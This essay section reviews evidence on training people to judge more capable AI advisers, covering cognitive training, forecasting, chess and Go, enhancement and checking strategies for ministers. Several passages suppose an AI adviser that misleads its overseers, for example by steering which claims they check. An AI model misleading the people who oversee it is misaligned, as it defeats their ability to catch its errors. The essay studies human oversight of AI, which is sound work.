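The exercise trains working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. People with better working memory tend to reason better, so it seemed a promising thing to train. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* cites a meta-analysis of 87 studies of such training. The gains, in standard deviations, shrank as the tests became less like the training:

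| Test | Gain | Where an average person would end up |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | 0.8 | Ahead of 79% of people |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 | Ahead of 62% |
| Reasoning, reading and arithmetic | Under 0.1 | Ahead of 54% at most |

Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants, covering working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. On average, training improved performance on tasks unlike those practiced by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points. But people who expect to improve may try harder on the final test, and journals are more likely to publish successes. When Gobet and Sala counted only studies whose comparison group also did some activity, and corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.00.

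One programme could work even if the average effect across programmes is zero, and many researchers in the field think the programmes are too different to average. Gobet and Sala checked for such differences and found that results varied between types of training no more than would be expected by chance.

The ACTIVE trial shows how long the benefits of training can last. From 1998, researchers randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to train their memory, reasoning or visual speed, or to receive no training. The training took up to ten sessions of just over an hour, and some people had booster sessions about one and three years later. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, followed 2,021 of them through their medical insurance records. With their results and those of earlier follow-ups, the picture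 is:

| Training | Share who clearly improved on the trained ability | Gain still present after ten years | Fewer dementia diagnoses over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 87% | Yes | Only with boosters |
| Reasoning | 74% | Yes | No |
| Memory | 26% | No | No |

The reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series. *Long-Term Benefits of Reasoning Training* (Marsiske, 2019) found that ten years later, its members had 1.9 times the odds of scoring higher on reasoning tests than their age and education predicted. That is an impressive result for about a dozen hours of practice, but the tests measured the ability they had practised.

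The dementia result attracted more attention. People who had speed training and boosters were diagnosed with dementia at a 25% lower rate than people with no training, while speed training without boosters made no difference. The researchers didn't mention the boosters in their registered plan, which they describe as an oversight. When they compared people who were randomly given boosters with people who qualified for them but weren't given them, the reduction was 19%, on the edge of statistical significance. The effect may well be real, but it concerns keeping abilities in old age, so it gives a healthy minister of fifty no reason to expect better judgement from the training.

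### An hour's training in forecasting

Training in judgement itself has done better. After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a US government research agency held forecasting tournaments to find better methods. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the project's first two years, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, such as whether a country would test a missile by a certain date.

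The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training, which took no more than an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, revise their forecasts by the right amount when new evidence arrived, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters in the first two years, and 6% to 7% better in the next two.

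A well-calibrated person who says "70%" every time, and is right 70% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A 10% improvement lowers that to 0.189, which is what a well-calibrated person would get by being right about 75% of the time, a large gain for an hour's work.

The trained group was still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. Returning forecasters had new training each year, so the project doesn't show how long the benefit lasts without a refresher. People who had already taken part for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so experience didn't replace training. The forecasters were keen volunteers, about two-thirds of them with some postgraduate education, so busy ministers might learn less.

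Among the trained forecasters, those who said they had compared the event with similar past ones tended to be more accurate. In the strait example, a judge would first ask how often similar naval stand-offs have led to war within a year, and then read the adviser's account of what makes this one different.

Better forecasting makes a person somewhat more useful as a check on an AI. On the earlier figures, training that raised a person's accuracy from 70% to 75% would cut how often they wrongly disagreed with the AI from about 28 in every 100 questions to 24, and they would still disagree with three or four of its five errors. But the AI would still be right in 86% of the disagreements, down from 89%.

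### Training people to resist bad advice

Forecasters in the tournaments made their own predictions and didn't have to judge a machine's. There is much less evidence on training people to judge a machine's conclusions. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, those whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others. The course didn't make them immune to those errors, but we can't tell whether it helped, because the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

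Experience in a subject may help people reject an AI's wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. The two groups didn't differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors seem to have been better at resisting the AI, though they still followed it far too often.

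A training course could easily seem to improve people's judgment when it had only taught them to follow the AI more often, so a test of the course would have to tell the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the share of cases in which people rightly followed or rightly overruled the AI rose from 62% to 67% as the researchers gave them more detailed advice. But people had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. They had just followed the AI more often, which raised their score because following it every time would have scored 75%.

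### What people have learned from chess and Go systems

People can also learn from the more capable system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to concepts people didn't already have. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it and it contained something missing from human games.

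Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. This shows that a system's private knowledge can sometimes be put into a form that experts can use. But the study was small, and the test positions illustrated the same concepts as the lessons, so it showed improvement only on similar problems. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so AlphaZero may use many concepts that nobody can teach.

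Go offers much more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players and strong programs became widely available.

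After AlphaGo, the shortfall on a typical move fell by about 0.6 percentage points. It fell by 1.1 points for the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games. These new moves had been 0.6 points worse on average than familiar ones, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

Shin and colleagues found good evidence that players did more than memorise the program's moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had left every known sequence. Players also responded better when opponents made moves the program wouldn't have made, where a memorised sequence can't help. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of anything else that changed so much in those two years.

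Games are about the best case for this kind of learning. A Go professional can have KataGo rate any move within seconds, play on from the position to see why the move is good, and repeat this thousands of times. Nothing is hidden from the players, every game has a definite winner, and nothing in KataGo's training rewards misleading the person studying it. A minister who wanted to learn statecraft from the adviser would get one result every few years and never see what the other choice would have led to.

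Even in Go, people didn't catch up with the programs. Their first 60 moves, the only ones the study covered, came closer to KataGo's standard, but Scientific American noted that this might not be enough to beat superhuman programs consistently. The programs also kept improving while people learned from them.

### Education, drugs and genetic selection

Education is the best-supported way to raise intelligence test scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of schooling adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. Most of this evidence concerns children and teenagers, so a minister might not gain as much from another year at university. Ritchie's earlier work suggests that schooling improves particular skills more than general ability.

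Stimulant drugs work within hours, but their effects are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of healthy adults, Carl Roberts and colleagues found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 for modafinil, and no clear gain for amphetamine. The drugs may help less with hard problems than with simple tests. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People on the drugs worked harder but chose less well. Modafinil might help a tired minister stay awake through the forty pages without making the minister any better at finding the mistake.

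Genetic selection could have larger effects, but only on people who haven't been born yet, and an embryo chosen next year wouldn't become a 30-year-old adviser until the late 2050s. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gain by assuming that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect prediction would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Real predictions are much less accurate, and Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the predictors of the time would gain about 2.5 points. Selecting over several generations or editing many genes at once could gain much more, but nobody has done either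 in people.

### Making people smarter before building superintelligence

Some people think these methods, or stronger ones, should be used before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with the time used to make some humans much more intelligent. Those humans could then work out how to build a superintelligence safely. He thinks today's researchers can't tell a good alignment plan from a bad one, and hopes that much smarter people would stop believing in plans that won't work.

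Two further arguments support the proposal. An enhanced person would start with human motives, while an AI system's motives depend on a training process that nobody fully understands. Bostrom also argues in *Superintelligence* that greater intelligence would probably help more with controlling AI than with building it, although smarter people could build dangerous AI sooner. Developers can make systems more powerful by trial and error and by buying faster computers, but they may have to solve the control problem correctly in advance, which takes foresight.

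One objection to training people is that it may be too slow. In 2026, AI systems took only a few months to erase the superforecasters' lead on market questions. If AI keeps improving at anything like this rate, any method that takes a generation will arrive far too late.

Yudkowsky would agree, which is why his plan starts with the halt. It would have to last for decades if enhancement meant choosing embryos, and governments haven't agreed to even a year. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but neither gene therapy nor the implants in current trials have been shown to improve anyone's reasoning. Under the plan, people would only have to become good enough to design a superintelligence they could trust, not match one, though nobody knows how much more intelligent they would need to be. Without a halt, enhancement can't protect people from the next few generations of AI.

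### Better at checking

The evidence is discouraging if the aim of training is to match the system. The ministers would have to improve faster than the system does, and on questions unlike any they had practised. There is stronger evidence that training can help people choose and carry out checks better, which is a more modest aim.

In the forecasting tournaments, whether people had received the hour of training explained more of the variation in their accuracy than their cognitive ability did. This is partly because the volunteers were all fairly able, so their ability varied less than the general population's. But the training took only an hour, whereas the differences in ability already existed.

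Changing the procedure can help people judge better without training them. Debate helped the human judges in a study by Carro and colleagues, although the researchers think the capability gap was larger for the humans than for the commercial AI models they tested as judges. Ministers could learn to forecast better and also hear a second system's objections.

Someone much weaker than a system can even learn to beat it. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used as their standard. Researchers had trained another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses. The search showed that KataGo often fails to detect that an opponent is slowly surrounding a ring of its stones. Pelrine studied this weakness and then exploited it without a computer's help, but remained far weaker than KataGo at Go in general.

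A course for ministers could teach them which claims to check in a long argument. Suppose the forty pages make 100 claims, one of which is wrong, and the ministers have time to check ten. If they pick at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the error. Now suppose they have learned to ask whether the conclusion would still hold without each claim, and they identify 25 that it depends on. If the error is among those, checking ten of them gives a 40% chance of finding it. If it isn't, missing it does no harm, because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The ministers could improve their odds this way without understanding any claim better, though they might misjudge which 25 matter, and a misleading adviser would try to make them do so.

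Judges could also practise habits that people seemed to lack in earlier experiments. One is to estimate, before searching for a mistake, how likely they are to find one. Another is to write down what evidence would change their minds before they ask for it.

To find out whether such a course works, a government could randomly assign officials to take it or not, then test both groups six months later on advice with planted errors. It could use the same test to choose its judges, with a second test to screen out people who scored well by luck. Scores varied widely among the people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI, so picking the right officials might achieve more than training all of them.

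The limits of transfer apply to this training too. Officials who practise on faulty arithmetic and invented sources may become good at finding those errors but no better at noticing a false assumption about a rival's intentions. The planted errors would therefore have to resemble the adviser's real ones as closely as possible. The government can build exercises from mistakes that somebody has already caught, or ask a second AI system to invent new ones, but it can't include kinds of mistake that nobody on its staff, and no system it can consult, has ever recognised.
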